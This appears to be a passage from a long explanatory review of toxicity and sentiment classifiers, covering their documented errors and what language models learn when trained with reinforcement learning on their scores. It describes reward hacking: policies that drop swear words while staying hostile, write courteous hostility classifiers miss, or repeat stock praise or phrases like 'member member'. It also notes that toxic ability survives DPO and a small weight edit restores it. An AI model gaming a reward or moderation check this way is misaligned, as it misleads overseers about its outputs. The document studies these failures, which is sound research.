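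Modern classifiers read words in context, so they can learn that a word is hostile in one sentence and friendly in another. However, training does little to teach them exceptions that are rare in the data. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, examined a widely used set of 86,000 tweets and found a correlation of 0.67 between containing a swear word and being labeled "toxic". They then trained RoBERTa on the tweets. It classified 94.2% of the test tweets correctly but flagged as toxic 64.7% of the non-toxic ones that contained a swear word.

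Their error rates imply that at most about 8% of the test tweets with swear words had a non-toxic label. A classifier that simply flagged every tweet with a swear word would therefore be right about at least 92% of them, so the shortcut costs very little accuracy. (Some of the 64.7% may be the annotators' mistakes, since Zhou and colleagues found many labelling errors in the test set.)

### Harmless texts that score high

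Perspective has shown the same weakness. In examples from Zhou and colleagues, it flagged a harmless statement with a swear word but missed an offensive one without overt swearing. Changing a sentence's spelling to represent African American English can also raise its toxicity score, even when the meaning stays the same. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) reports that Perspective gave "I can't forget you" a score of 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" 0.24. The score rose from 0.03 to 0.76 with Detoxify's original model and from 0.02 to 0.53 with its "unbiased" model.

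Measuring how often a classifier makes such errors takes more than a few hand-picked pairs. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built a systematic test using a method from software engineering, where testers check one function of a program at a time. They chose 29 abilities to test after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 staff members of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, such as "I hate immigrants". The other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants". Five annotators labelled each sentence, and the researchers kept the 3,728 sentences for which at least four annotators agreed with the intended label.

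They tested Perspective in December 2020, counting a sentence as hateful if its "identity attack" score reached 50%. (They chose this score over "toxicity" because it is closer to their definition of hate speech.) Perspective got 89.5% of the hateful sentences right but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. Its accuracy on the harmless sentences varied enormously:

| Harmless sentences | Correct |
|---|---|
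| Swearing that attacks nobody | 98.0% |
| Praise for a social group | 54.0% |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group they once insulted | 28.4% |
| Objections to hate that refer to it directly | 18.4% |
| Objections to hate that quote it | 15.6% |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | 3.8% |

The last row amounts to 5 correct answers out of 133. A sentence of that kind shares most of its words with a hateful one, and the word that reverses the meaning is short and common. Two BERT models that the researchers trained on tweets did little better, with about 12% and 13%. (BERT is a general-purpose language model from 2018 that RoBERTa builds on.)

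The first row shows that a classifier can learn when a word is harmless, at least for swear words and attacks on groups. It doesn't show the same for Perspective's toxicity score, which covers rudeness of every kind and which researchers use far more often as a reward. The other failures are also avoidable, since the RoBERTa hate-speech model that Hugging Face uses as a reward classified nearly all of HateCheck's test cases correctly.

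### Hostile texts that score low

Classifiers that rely on offensive vocabulary can also miss implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs, threats or swearing, often through a stereotype. HateCheck includes one test of this kind. Perspective classified 85% of its examples correctly, but they are blunt, such as the claim that a group belongs in a zoo.

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen et al., 2022) used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to produce a much larger collection of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. Half are toxic and half benign, and 98.2% contain no profanity or slurs. On a part of the collection that human annotators had checked, two existing classifiers, one based on BERT and the other on RoBERTa, each had an AUC of 0.57, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The collection includes some statements chosen to be hard for the BERT-based model, so that model's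 score may be lower than it would be on a random sample.

Training the two classifiers on ToxiGen raised their AUCs to 0.96 and 0.93 on the same test. On three sets of human-written text, the AUCs started between 0.47 and 0.65 and rose only to between 0.54 and 0.71. The classifiers had apparently learned more about how GPT-3 phrases its statements than about implicit hate in general.

Commercial services also miss many of the toxic statements in ToxiGen. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five of these services in 2024. Perspective missed 75.4% of the toxic ToxiGen statements and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the benign ones. OpenAI's moderation service missed the fewest toxic statements, at 33.2%. On Civil Comments, where hostility is more explicit, Perspective missed 20.9% of the toxic comments.

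These miss rates depend on a cut-off, which a filter needs but a reward doesn't, so AUC is a better measure for a reward. Perspective's AUC was 0.97 on Civil Comments and 0.83 on the same statements, even though most of the toxic ones fell below the cut-off. As a reward, it would still tend to give higher rewards to the benign statements than to the toxic ones, but probably by a small margin.

To find out which words caused the errors, Hartmann and colleagues masked words in different combinations and calculated how much each contributed to the score. In hateful ToxiGen statements that Perspective missed, "lucky", "protect" and "greatest" were among the words that lowered the score most. In harmless social media posts that it flagged, "loser" and "coward" were among those that raised it most. Two of the researchers then read a sample of the errors and attributed 24% of Perspective's misses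 to implicit wording and only 8% to positive words.

### Genres, names and negation in sentiment classifiers

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) trained a linear classifier on IMDb film reviews and looked at the words with the largest weights. "Romantic" counted as positive, while "horror", "script" and "jesus" counted as negative. "Horror" can simply name a film's genre, but it got a negative weight because it appeared more often in negative reviews than in positive ones.

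To measure how much classifiers depend on such words, the researchers paid people to reverse the opinion in about 2,400 reviews while changing as little as possible. A rewritten horror review still mentions horror but now recommends the film. The linear classifier's accuracy dropped from 80% on the original reviews to 51% on the rewritten ones, no better than guessing. BERT's dropped only from 87.4% to 82.2%. DistilBERT, which Ramamurthy and colleagues used as a sentiment reward, is a compressed version of BERT, so genre words probably affect it much less than they affect a linear classifier.

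Even words that express an opinion can mislead a classifier. *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns* (2022) describes a set of about 6,000 IMDb reviews, each containing adjectives from either a positive list (such as "great" and "excellent") or a negative list (such as "terrible" and "awful"), but not both. The adjectives matched the review's label in 67% of cases. In the rest, the reviewer may, for example, have been praising one actor in a bad film or denying that the film was awful.

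Sentiment classifiers have failed worst on negation. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software one ability at a time, which HateCheck later adapted. They applied it to the sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and to versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained on film reviews. Some tests use simple sentences with an obvious answer. Others change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a name in a tweet to an airline, and count a failure if the predicted sentiment changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1. The table gives the failure rates in percent.

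| Test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated complaint | "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Complaint negated at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Negated praise with words in between | "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
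| Question answered with "no" | "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |
| New personal name | "Jon" becomes "Sean" | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| New place name | "Cuba" becomes "Canada" | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |

The commercial services handled some negations correctly when "not" was right next to the complaint, but almost none when the negation came later or was separated from the opinion. RoBERTa did far better on most of these tests, though it still misclassified more than half of the questions answered with "no".

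An ordinary accuracy test would have missed much of this. On film-review sentences that contained some form of negation, BERT was 91.5% accurate and RoBERTa 93.9%. People rarely write sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday", so a classifier can fail on them without losing much accuracy. But a language model trained with reinforcement learning may come to write a construction that the classifier misjudges far more often than people do.

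The services date from 2019 and 2020, and their current versions may do better.

### Moderation models of 2025 and 2026

Many newer moderation systems are language models that apply a written policy. They detect more hostility than older classifiers, but they still miss polite hostility more often than blunt hostility. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) compares 4,745 hateful posts with texts that present the same hostile position as a reasonable-sounding argument, and with even subtler versions. The table shows the percentage of texts that each model recognised as hateful.

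| Model | Original posts | Reasoned argument | Subtlest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateRoBERTa, an older type of classifier | 68.9 | 12.3 | 3.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 71.2 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 82.2 | 61.1 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B (Alibaba) | 57.9 | 27.7 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.8 |
| Average of all 12 models tested | 76.8 | 43.5 | 21.2 |

The texts themselves account for part of the decline. When three trained annotators checked 500 examples, at least two of them found a hostile position in 85% of the reasoned arguments but only 64% of the subtlest versions. The main test also contained no harmless texts, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Still, the models' average detection rate for the reasoned arguments was only about half the annotators' rate.

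The three moderation models in the table are small, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model, did better than all three in every column, which suggests that a stronger language model relies less on surface wording. But GPT-5 mini costs more to run on every output during training.

The opposite error also persists. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems, four general-purpose language models and Perspective on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. For each post, at least five members of the relevant community had judged whether the use of the slur was reclaimed. No system reliably agreed with them, and those built for moderation did about as well as the others. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The general-purpose models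 included GPT-4o, which was more than two years old by then, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

### What these errors would reward

All of these tests scored fixed texts, and none trained a language model on the scores. But we can predict what a model would learn from such training by combining the test results with the formula for the end point of penalised training.

If the reward is the toxicity logit with its sign reversed, leaving out the swear word from the worked example raises the reward by 3.0. With $\beta=1$, this multiplies the odds of the clean version against the original by $e^{3.0}\approx20$, which is how many times more common the word was in toxic comments than in others. With $\beta=0.5$, the factor is 400. The calculation doesn't depend on what the sentence means, so the policy should drop the word from insults and friendly exclamations alike, and the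 reward should rise as much for an insult as for a compliment. Similarly, if a classifier scores objections to hate as hateful, the policy would get a higher reward by not objecting.

A sentiment reward should encourage extra praise, because another "wonderful" tends to raise the score even when nothing else in the text justifies it. Added praise also seldom lowers the score by much. In CheckList, adding a phrase like "You are extraordinary" to a tweet lowered the sentiment score by more than 0.1 in at most 12.6% of cases, though the test didn't count how often the score rose. The model should also learn to praise more bluntly, because a classifier that fails on negation scores "I thought it would be awful, but it wasn't" as a complaint. Praise words might help under a toxicity reward too, but probably less, because few of Perspective's misses came from positive words.

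The third prediction is that a policy would still make some hostile claims, but courteously. Suppose that, for a provocative prompt, the starting model writes a blunt insult 60% of the time, a courteous but hostile claim 30% of the time and something harmless 10% of the time. If the classifier gives the courteous and the harmless outputs the same score, the formula keeps their ratio at three to one. Once training eliminates the insults, 75% of the outputs are courteous but hostile and 25% are harmless. Hostile outputs have only fallen from 90% to 75%, but the classifier now gives every output a good score.

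The shift would be smaller if the classifier scored polite hostility even slightly worse, as Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen suggests it often does. It would also be smaller for ordinary prompts, where most outputs are already harmless, but detoxification methods tend to select provocative prompts. Researchers have already shown that reinforcement learning can make a model produce more implicit toxicity that classifiers miss.

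## What models learn when rewarded for low toxicity scores

The predictions about dropped swear words and polite hostility came from a formula and from tests on fixed texts. Researchers have also trained language models on toxicity scores, mostly using GPT-2 and other models from 2019 to 2021. The scores nearly always fell, but it is harder to tell how the text itself changed because most of these studies evaluated the model with the same classifier they had used to train it.

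### The TRL runs

Hugging Face tested three of its models from the TRL recipe, in which the RoBERTa hate-speech model supplies the reward. Each model added 30 tokens to toxic comments from a dataset not used in training. The table shows the mean toxicity of 400 continuations, with standard deviations in brackets. The last two columns are calculated from the unrounded figures.

| Model | Before training | After training | Reduction | Standard error of the reduction |
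|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.163 (0.300) | 0.115 (0.251) | 0.048 | 0.020 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.188 (0.318) | 0.092 (0.210) | 0.097 | 0.019 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.170 (0.303) | 0.151 (0.280) | 0.019 | 0.021 |

The standard error estimates how much the reduction would vary from one set of samples to the next. If the samples are independent, it is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{before}}^2+s_{\text{after}}^2}{400}}$$

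where $s$ is the standard deviation. For GPT-Neo 2.7B the reduction is about five standard errors, far too large to be luck. For GPT-J it is less than one, so chance alone could easily produce it. (If both versions of a model continued the same 400 comments, comparing them comment by comment might give a more precise answer, but that takes the individual scores.)

The standard deviations are nearly twice the means, which suggests that most continuations scored close to 0 and a few scored very high. The means therefore mostly reflect how often a model wrote text that the classifier flagged.

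GPT-J's poor result may have more to do with limited hardware than with the model's size. To fit the 6-billion-parameter model on one graphics card, Hugging Face left some of its layers untrained, and it suggests training more of them. It also found the largest models hard to train because they could collapse if the learning rate was too high.

Hugging Face measured toxicity with its evaluation library's standard metric. By default, that metric uses the same RoBERTa hate-speech model that supplied the reward, and Hugging Face doesn't mention changing it. If it kept the default, the table shows only that two of the three policies learned to earn more reward on unfamiliar prompts. It doesn't show whether readers would find their text less hateful. The GPT-J result is easier to interpret because the model's score showed no clear improvement even on the classifier used to train it.

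### PPO, Quark and DPO on GPT-2 Large

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, ran a larger experiment with Perspective as the reward. They trained GPT-2 Large on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and tested it on 10,000 others, all of them non-toxic. They compared PPO, with a KL penalty, to a method of their own called Quark, which repeats three steps:

1. The policy writes continuations, and Perspective scores them.
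2. The program ranks all the continuations collected so far, splits them into five equal groups and marks each one with a tag for its group.
3. The policy learns to predict the tagged texts token by token, as in ordinary language-model training, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

When the policy writes new text, the program gives it the tag of the least toxic group. The policy has learned what text in each group looks like, so the tag prompts it to write text like that group's.

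Other researchers have used direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which needs no reward during training. It learns from pairs of texts, a preferred one $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$, by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over the pairs. Here $\sigma$ is the squashing function that turns a logit into a probability, and the other symbols have the same meanings as before. The loss falls when the policy makes the preferred text more likely, and the rejected text less likely, than the starting model did. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, took the preferred texts from ordinary GPT-2 and the rejected ones from a GPT-2 that a small toxicity classifier steered towards toxic language. So a classifier shaped the training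 data, but the policy never received its scores.

*Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists results for all three methods. The table below adds the base model's results reported by Lu and colleagues. Maximum toxicity and toxicity probability are the two usual measures, based on 25 continuations per prompt. The diversity columns show the number of different two-word and three-word sequences in a text relative to its length.

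| Model | Maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Diversity, two words | Diversity, three words | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, from Yidou-Weng and colleagues | 0.385 | 0.254 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 25.57 |
| GPT-2 Large, from Lu and colleagues | 0.527 | 0.520 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 11.31 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 12.47 |
| DPO | 0.180 | 0.026 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 21.59 |

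All three methods cut the toxicity figures sharply, but the size of the cut is uncertain because the rows come from different studies. Lu and colleagues produced the PPO and Quark results, querying Perspective between January and May 2022. The two figures for the same base model differ by 0.142, probably in large part because Perspective changed between the measurements. Lu and colleagues took their base figure from an earlier paper, so their before-and-after comparison may also span two versions of Perspective.

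DPO's lead of 0.016 over Quark means little when scores for a single unchanged model differ by 0.142. Quark's lead over PPO is more reliable because Lu and colleagues ran both.

Lu and colleagues also asked people which of two continuations was less rude or disrespectful. Quark's text won in 21% of pairs, the base model's won in 7%, and neither won in the other 72%. When Quark was compared with PPO, each won in 12% of pairs, although Quark's text had lower toxicity scores from Perspective.

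These differences look small beside a fall in toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.035, partly because a rater sees one continuation from each model, whereas Perspective's figure depends on the worst of 25. With non-toxic prompts, most single continuations from the base model are harmless anyway. The ratings are still the most useful evidence in the study because they don't depend on Perspective, and they suggest that training on its scores made the text somewhat less offensive to people.

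### Better text or blander text

In the table by Yidou-Weng and colleagues, all three trained models have a lower perplexity than the base model. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities that a reference model, here GPT-2 XL, gives to the tokens of a text:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

If the reference model gave every token a probability of 1/25, the perplexity would be 25. Researchers often treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency, but text that keeps repeating a phrase also has low perplexity, because the reference model assigns the phrase a high probability after a few repetitions.

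*TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), an earlier paper with the same figures, therefore treats the low perplexities as a warning of repetitive or unnatural text. For PPO and Quark, that interpretation relies on mismatched figures. Lu and colleagues list the base model's perplexity as 11.31, not 25.57, so the two studies must have sampled or measured the text differently. Compared with 11.31, perplexity rose by 26% with PPO and 10% with Quark. Wu and colleagues, who also rewarded GPT-2 Large with Perspective scores, saw perplexity rise too. The perplexities are therefore not evidence that PPO and Quark made the text more repetitive, though they may have done so a little, since two-word diversity fell from 0.85 to 0.80.

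The evidence that the text becomes blander is much stronger for DPO, because *TRACE Back from the Future* reports its own DPO run alongside the base model. Perplexity fell from 25.57 to 21.59, and both diversity measures fell too. The entropy of the continuations, which measures how unpredictable they are for a given prompt, fell from 52.06 to 39.52. That drop is equivalent to dividing the number of equally likely continuations by about 6,000 if the entropy is in bits, or by about 280,000 if it is in nats.

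A DPO run on Gemma 2B, a Google model from 2024, gave similar results. Maximum toxicity fell from 0.359 to 0.222, perplexity from 15.75 to 14.39, and two-word diversity from 0.86 to 0.74. A GPT-4 model rated samples from both versions, and its ratings rose from 4.39 to 4.65 for non-toxicity and from 3.76 to 3.94 for fluency, but fell from 2.93 to 2.86 for diversity. The texts read at least as well after DPO but were less varied, which someone reading one answer at a time might never notice.

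Human ratings are another reason to distrust perplexity as a measure of quality. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, raters found Quark's text more fluent than the base model's in 26% of pairs and less fluent in 19%, even though Quark's text had higher perplexity.

A language model can get low Perspective scores without losing variety. *TRACE Back from the Future* proposes a method that changes the probability of each next token as the model writes, without changing the model's weights. It lowered the maximum toxicity to 0.163, below any of the three trained models, with a two-word diversity of 0.85.

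Its toxicity classifier gives every token a fixed weight and multiplies the weights together, so it ignores word order, like the bag-of-words classifier in the worked example on swear words. A simple statistical model of the text then estimates which next tokens are likely to lead to toxic words later. The classifier imitates Perspective less accurately than a neural network can, yet it was enough to eliminate most of the toxicity that Perspective detected. So on these prompts, a model can get most of the way to a low score by choosing different words. This doesn't prove that PPO and Quark did the same, because none of these studies checked whether their policies had become less hostile or only more polite.

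### A policy that wrote "member member"

In a small experiment in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) trained DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2, to continue the single prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. The only reward was the "non-toxic" logit of an off-the-shelf toxicity classifier, and there was no KL penalty.

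Near the end of training, the policy typically wrote "member member" or "contributor contributor". Zhao and colleagues call the repetition "a quirk of the toxicity model" that appeared because nothing in the training preserved fluency. (These examples come from their own method, which adds an extra step to ordinary reinforcement learning. The ordinary methods reached almost the same average reward.)

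This failure differs somewhat from the one in the Sudoku experiments, where the classifier accepted invalid grids. Here the classifier correctly labels "member member" harmless, but its logit apparently ranks the phrase above other harmless phrases, such as "good man", and this ranking has nothing to do with toxicity or sense. According to the formula for the end point of training, the policy increasingly concentrates its probability on the highest-scoring output as $\beta$ approaches zero. Among harmless outputs, accidental differences between logits then decide which one the policy favors.

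A strong KL penalty restored the variety. With $\beta=10$, the policy wrote phrases like "world leader" and "college professor". At that setting, a logit 10 points higher than another output's multiplies an output's relative odds by only 2.7. Zhao and colleagues also tried $\beta=0.1$ and $\beta=1$, but the results were essentially the same as training without a penalty.

The same experiment showed a limit on what training removes. Because the policy wrote only two tokens, the researchers could calculate the exact probability that it would use any of 19 offensive tokens. Ordinary reinforcement learning methods, including PPO, lowered this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all, because they directly lower the probability of only the outputs that the policy happens to write. The policy wrote 500 outputs at each step, so once the chance of an offensive output is 1 in 10,000, one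 appears only about every 20 steps, and training has few examples to penalize.

Zhao and colleagues also train a second model to find low-reward outputs that the policy could still plausibly write, and then make those outputs less likely. The probability of an offensive token kept falling and ended much lower, without reducing average reward. Two models can therefore both have average toxicity scores close to zero but produce quite different numbers of rare failures.

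This experiment used one prompt and two-token outputs, so it shows what can happen but doesn't predict the results of normal training. A policy that has to continue thousands of different prompts can't use one phrase for all of them as easily, although the BLEURT experiment shows that repetition can also score well in long texts.

### Whether training removes the toxic ability

A model that no longer writes toxic text may have lost the ability to do so, or it may just rarely use it. To find out which, Lee and colleagues examined the internals of GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO. On the 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that provoke the most toxic continuations, the model's average Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 after DPO, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

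Part of each layer in GPT-2 consists of small units called neurons. If $x$ is the list of numbers that represents the text so far, the neurons in a layer together add

$$\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

to it. The key vector $k_i$ determines when neuron $i$ becomes active, the function $f$ converts the match between $x$ and $k_i$ into a strength, and the value vector $v_i$ is what the neuron contributes. Some value vectors make particular words more likely.

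To find the neurons that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues first trained a simple classifier on GPT-2's internal representations of 561,808 Jigsaw comments. It was 94% accurate on held-out comments. They then searched for neurons whose value vectors pointed in the same direction as the classifier's weights. Several of these vectors promoted swear words, and others promoted insults such as "idiots" or "hypocritical". Subtracting one such vector while GPT-2 was writing, before any further training, lowered its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

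DPO left these value vectors almost untouched. Every set of weights in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means the same direction. But many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in $x$ that activated the toxic neurons less. Lee and colleagues concluded that training had bypassed the toxic ability without removing it.

Reversing the effect confirmed that the model could still produce toxic text. Of the 98,304 such neurons in GPT-2 Medium, seven had their key vectors made ten times larger so that they activated more easily. This brought the toxicity score back to 0.458, while perplexity stayed at 23.3.

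Their sample outputs show the bypass. After the prompt "Holy", the original model produced a swear word, and the trained one continued with "cow, this is a great book!" After "You are such a piece of", the original produced a swear word again, while the trained model produced "work", still a mild insult, and then praised the person's work. In both examples the change begins with a single word, as the lexical shortcut would predict, but the rest of the sentence also became friendlier.

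A later paper, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), disputes part of this explanation. It tested several models by taking the version from before DPO training and setting the activity of its toxic neurons to the levels seen after training. If DPO worked mainly by quietening those neurons, this change should have produced most of the reduction in toxicity that training did. It produced between 2.5% and 24% of that reduction, depending on the model.

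The two findings are compatible. The reversal shows that seven neurons are enough to make the trained model toxic again, but not that DPO reduced toxicity through them. Most of the reduction seems to come from elsewhere in the network. Wherever it comes from, someone with access to the weights can undo the training with a very small edit.

Both papers studied DPO. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO spreads its changes so thinly because it penalises distance from the starting model. PPO with a KL penalty also penalises this distance, so it is reasonable to expect the same kind of bypass in a policy trained with PPO on a toxicity reward, but neither study tested one.

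### Grading a policy with a classifier like its reward

A policy's measured toxicity can change completely depending on whether the classifier used to grade it is the one that trained it, a related one, or an unrelated one. Suppose 60% of a policy's outputs are courteous but hostile, and the reward classifier misses all of them. Graded with that classifier, the policy has a toxicity rate of 0%. A second classifier trained on the same comments might miss 90% of the hostile outputs and flag 6% of all outputs as toxic. An unrelated classifier that misses 25% of the hostile outputs would flag 45% of the same texts.

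Lu and colleagues used Perspective for both training and grading, as Wu and colleagues did. In their DPO experiment, Lee and colleagues used Perspective only for grading, but this may not be a fully independent check. The classifier that produced the toxic examples was trained on comments released by Jigsaw, the company behind Perspective. If those comments contain systematic labelling errors, both classifiers may have picked them up.

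Detoxify, the most common open replacement for Perspective, was also trained on Jigsaw's data and so inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026). A policy that exploits a mistake in Perspective may well exploit the same mistake in Detoxify.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Eighteen are critiques of the tool itself, and the other 223 divide as follows:

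| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline for comparison with other toxicity or hate-speech detectors | 83 |
| Evaluation of language models | 61 |
| Measurement of toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| Filtering of training data for language models | 29 |

One position paper describes a loop that runs through this research. Researchers label training data with Perspective's scores, train models on those labels, and then evaluate the models with Perspective. A model that has learned Perspective's errors scores well because the evaluation contains the same errors. This mechanism is hard to dispute, but the paper bases its account on a reading of the literature and does not measure how much the loop inflates scores, so the size of the effect is unknown.

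High scores from one classifier or judge sometimes fail to hold up under a second, as happened with the policies that Liu and colleagues trained. In other cases, a different judge confirms the improvement. Lu and colleagues' human raters preferred Quark's text to the base model's, and GPT-4 gave the DPO version of Gemma a better rating for non-toxicity. Both results point to a real but modest reduction in toxicity. Whether or not it confirms the improvement, a new judge provides useful information that retesting with the reward classifier does not.

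### Perspective's silent changes and its closure

Even researchers who accept Perspective's scores can't assume they will stay the same. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers that users could select, and Pozzobon and colleagues found signs of updates that Jigsaw had never formally announced. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the changes that nearly halved the number of toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts also altered the ranking of the 37 models in the toxicity test of HELM, a widely used benchmark for language models, so a model's rank depended partly on when its outputs were scored.

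Updates were meant to catch new slurs and coded insults that a frozen classifier would miss. But if Jigsaw replaced the classifier halfway through a reinforcement learning run, the reward would change without any sign of it in the researcher's own code. None of the studies here reports such a case.

Hartmann and colleagues describe two further properties of the service that affect how to read its scores:

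- Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation didn't mention. Continuations of 20 to 48 tokens normally fit within this limit. In a longer output, a policy could write anything after the cut-off without affecting its reward.
- Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic and half non-toxic. They argue that a score of 0.5 therefore doesn't correspond to the share of readers who would object, in spite of Jigsaw's own explanation of the scores. If they are right, the usual threshold for toxicity probability has no simple meaning in terms of readers.

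The first point also casts some doubt on a result by Yidou-Weng and colleagues, who report low toxicity in 1,000-token continuations from a newer relative of the *TRACE* method. Continuations of that length have several thousand characters, so unless the researchers sent them in pieces, Perspective scored little more than the opening of each.

After Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, nobody will be able to rescore the outputs behind older detoxification results with a common version of it. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will be able to check a new classifier against the old one. But the archive won't include scores for the outputs of newly trained policies. Researchers won't be able to validly compare a policy trained in 2027 with PPO's 0.218 or Quark's 0.196 unless someone retrains those models and scores all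 of them with the same new classifier.

For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible and otherwise open classifiers with calibrated scores and fixed versions. They don't think a ready replacement exists. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but its underlying model can change, as Perspective's did. Moderation models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma can be downloaded and kept unchanged, but their classifications depend on a written definition in the prompt. Researchers seldom record prompt versions more carefully than Jigsaw recorded model versions.

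## What models learn when rewarded for positive sentiment or emotion

Training a model to be positive requires changing far more of its writing than training it to avoid toxicity, because models seldom write toxic text, while ordinary text is often neutral, mixed or critical. The side effects are also easier to see. In several experiments, the model used the same few stock phrases or a single theme in nearly everything it wrote.

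In some of these cases, the classifier correctly scored the text as more positive, but the text no longer responded to the prompt.

### Film reviews

In the standard test, a language model continues the opening of an IMDb film review and gets a higher reward for a more positive continuation. Anand and Getzen (2024) ran this test in *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?* with a GPT-2 that they had first trained on IMDb reviews. A DistilBERT classifier, also trained on IMDb, provided the reward. On prompts held out from training, the mean sentiment score rose from 0.27 to 0.80.

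PPO achieved this with tiny changes to the network. Almost all the weights kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with their original values, and the value vectors that promote words like "useless" and "mediocre" barely changed. Lee and colleagues had found much the same after DPO training against toxicity, so PPO on a sentiment reward also seems to leave the unwanted ability in place.

We can't tell from a mean score of 0.80 what the policy writes. The experiment by Ramamurthy and colleagues is more useful for that because people also rated the outputs. Three raters judged each of 100 samples per model for sentiment and coherence. The last column of the table shows variety, measured as the number of two-word sequences that appear only once across all of a model's outputs.

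| Text | Classifier's sentiment score | Human rating of sentiment | Human rating of coherence | Word pairs used only once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.489 | 3.10 | 3.60 | 47,620 |
| PPO with the KL penalty | 0.602 | 3.58 | 3.46 | 45,158 |
| PPO without the penalty | 0.838 | 4.36 | 3.16 | 31,181 |
| The original human reviews | – | 3.01 | 4.13 | – |

The raters and the classifier put the three models in the same order for sentiment, so the higher scores reflect a real change. But without the penalty, coherence fell and a third of the unique word pairs disappeared. (The raters often disagreed with one another, so small differences mean little. The drop in coherence from 3.60 to 3.46 could easily be chance. The further drop to 3.16 probably isn't.)

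Ramamurthy and colleagues report that without the penalty, the policy learned to write positive phrases such as "worth watching" whatever the context. One sample prompt praises the unsettling realism of an Ingmar Bergman film about war. The policy continued it with "Great Movie! I highly recommend these movies!" and repeated itself, adding a new star rating each time. Another prompt describes a thriller in which a jealous wife with a drinking problem disappears. Within a sentence or so, the policy was describing "a wonderful family movie with a wonderful soundtrack and wonderful characters", called *A Very Merry Christmas*.

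Both continuations are glowing, so the classifier is right to rate them as positive. They are poor continuations, but the reward didn't measure that. The KL penalty has to discourage such continuations, which it can do because the starting model rarely follows a description of a grim thriller with praise for a Christmas film. Even with the penalty, the policy ended its continuation of the Bergman review by urging readers to buy the DVD.

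A better classifier doesn't clearly help here. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained one version of the reward on 2,000 reviews and another on 20,000, then scored the resulting policies with a classifier trained on all the data. The PPO policies scored 0.598 and 0.605, a difference well within the variation between runs. The researchers conclude that improving the reward improves the policy, and their own variant of PPO did gain slightly more, rising from 0.599 to 0.637. But these runs kept the KL penalty, which holds a policy close to its starting model, so the policies may never have produced the texts on which the two classifiers disagree.

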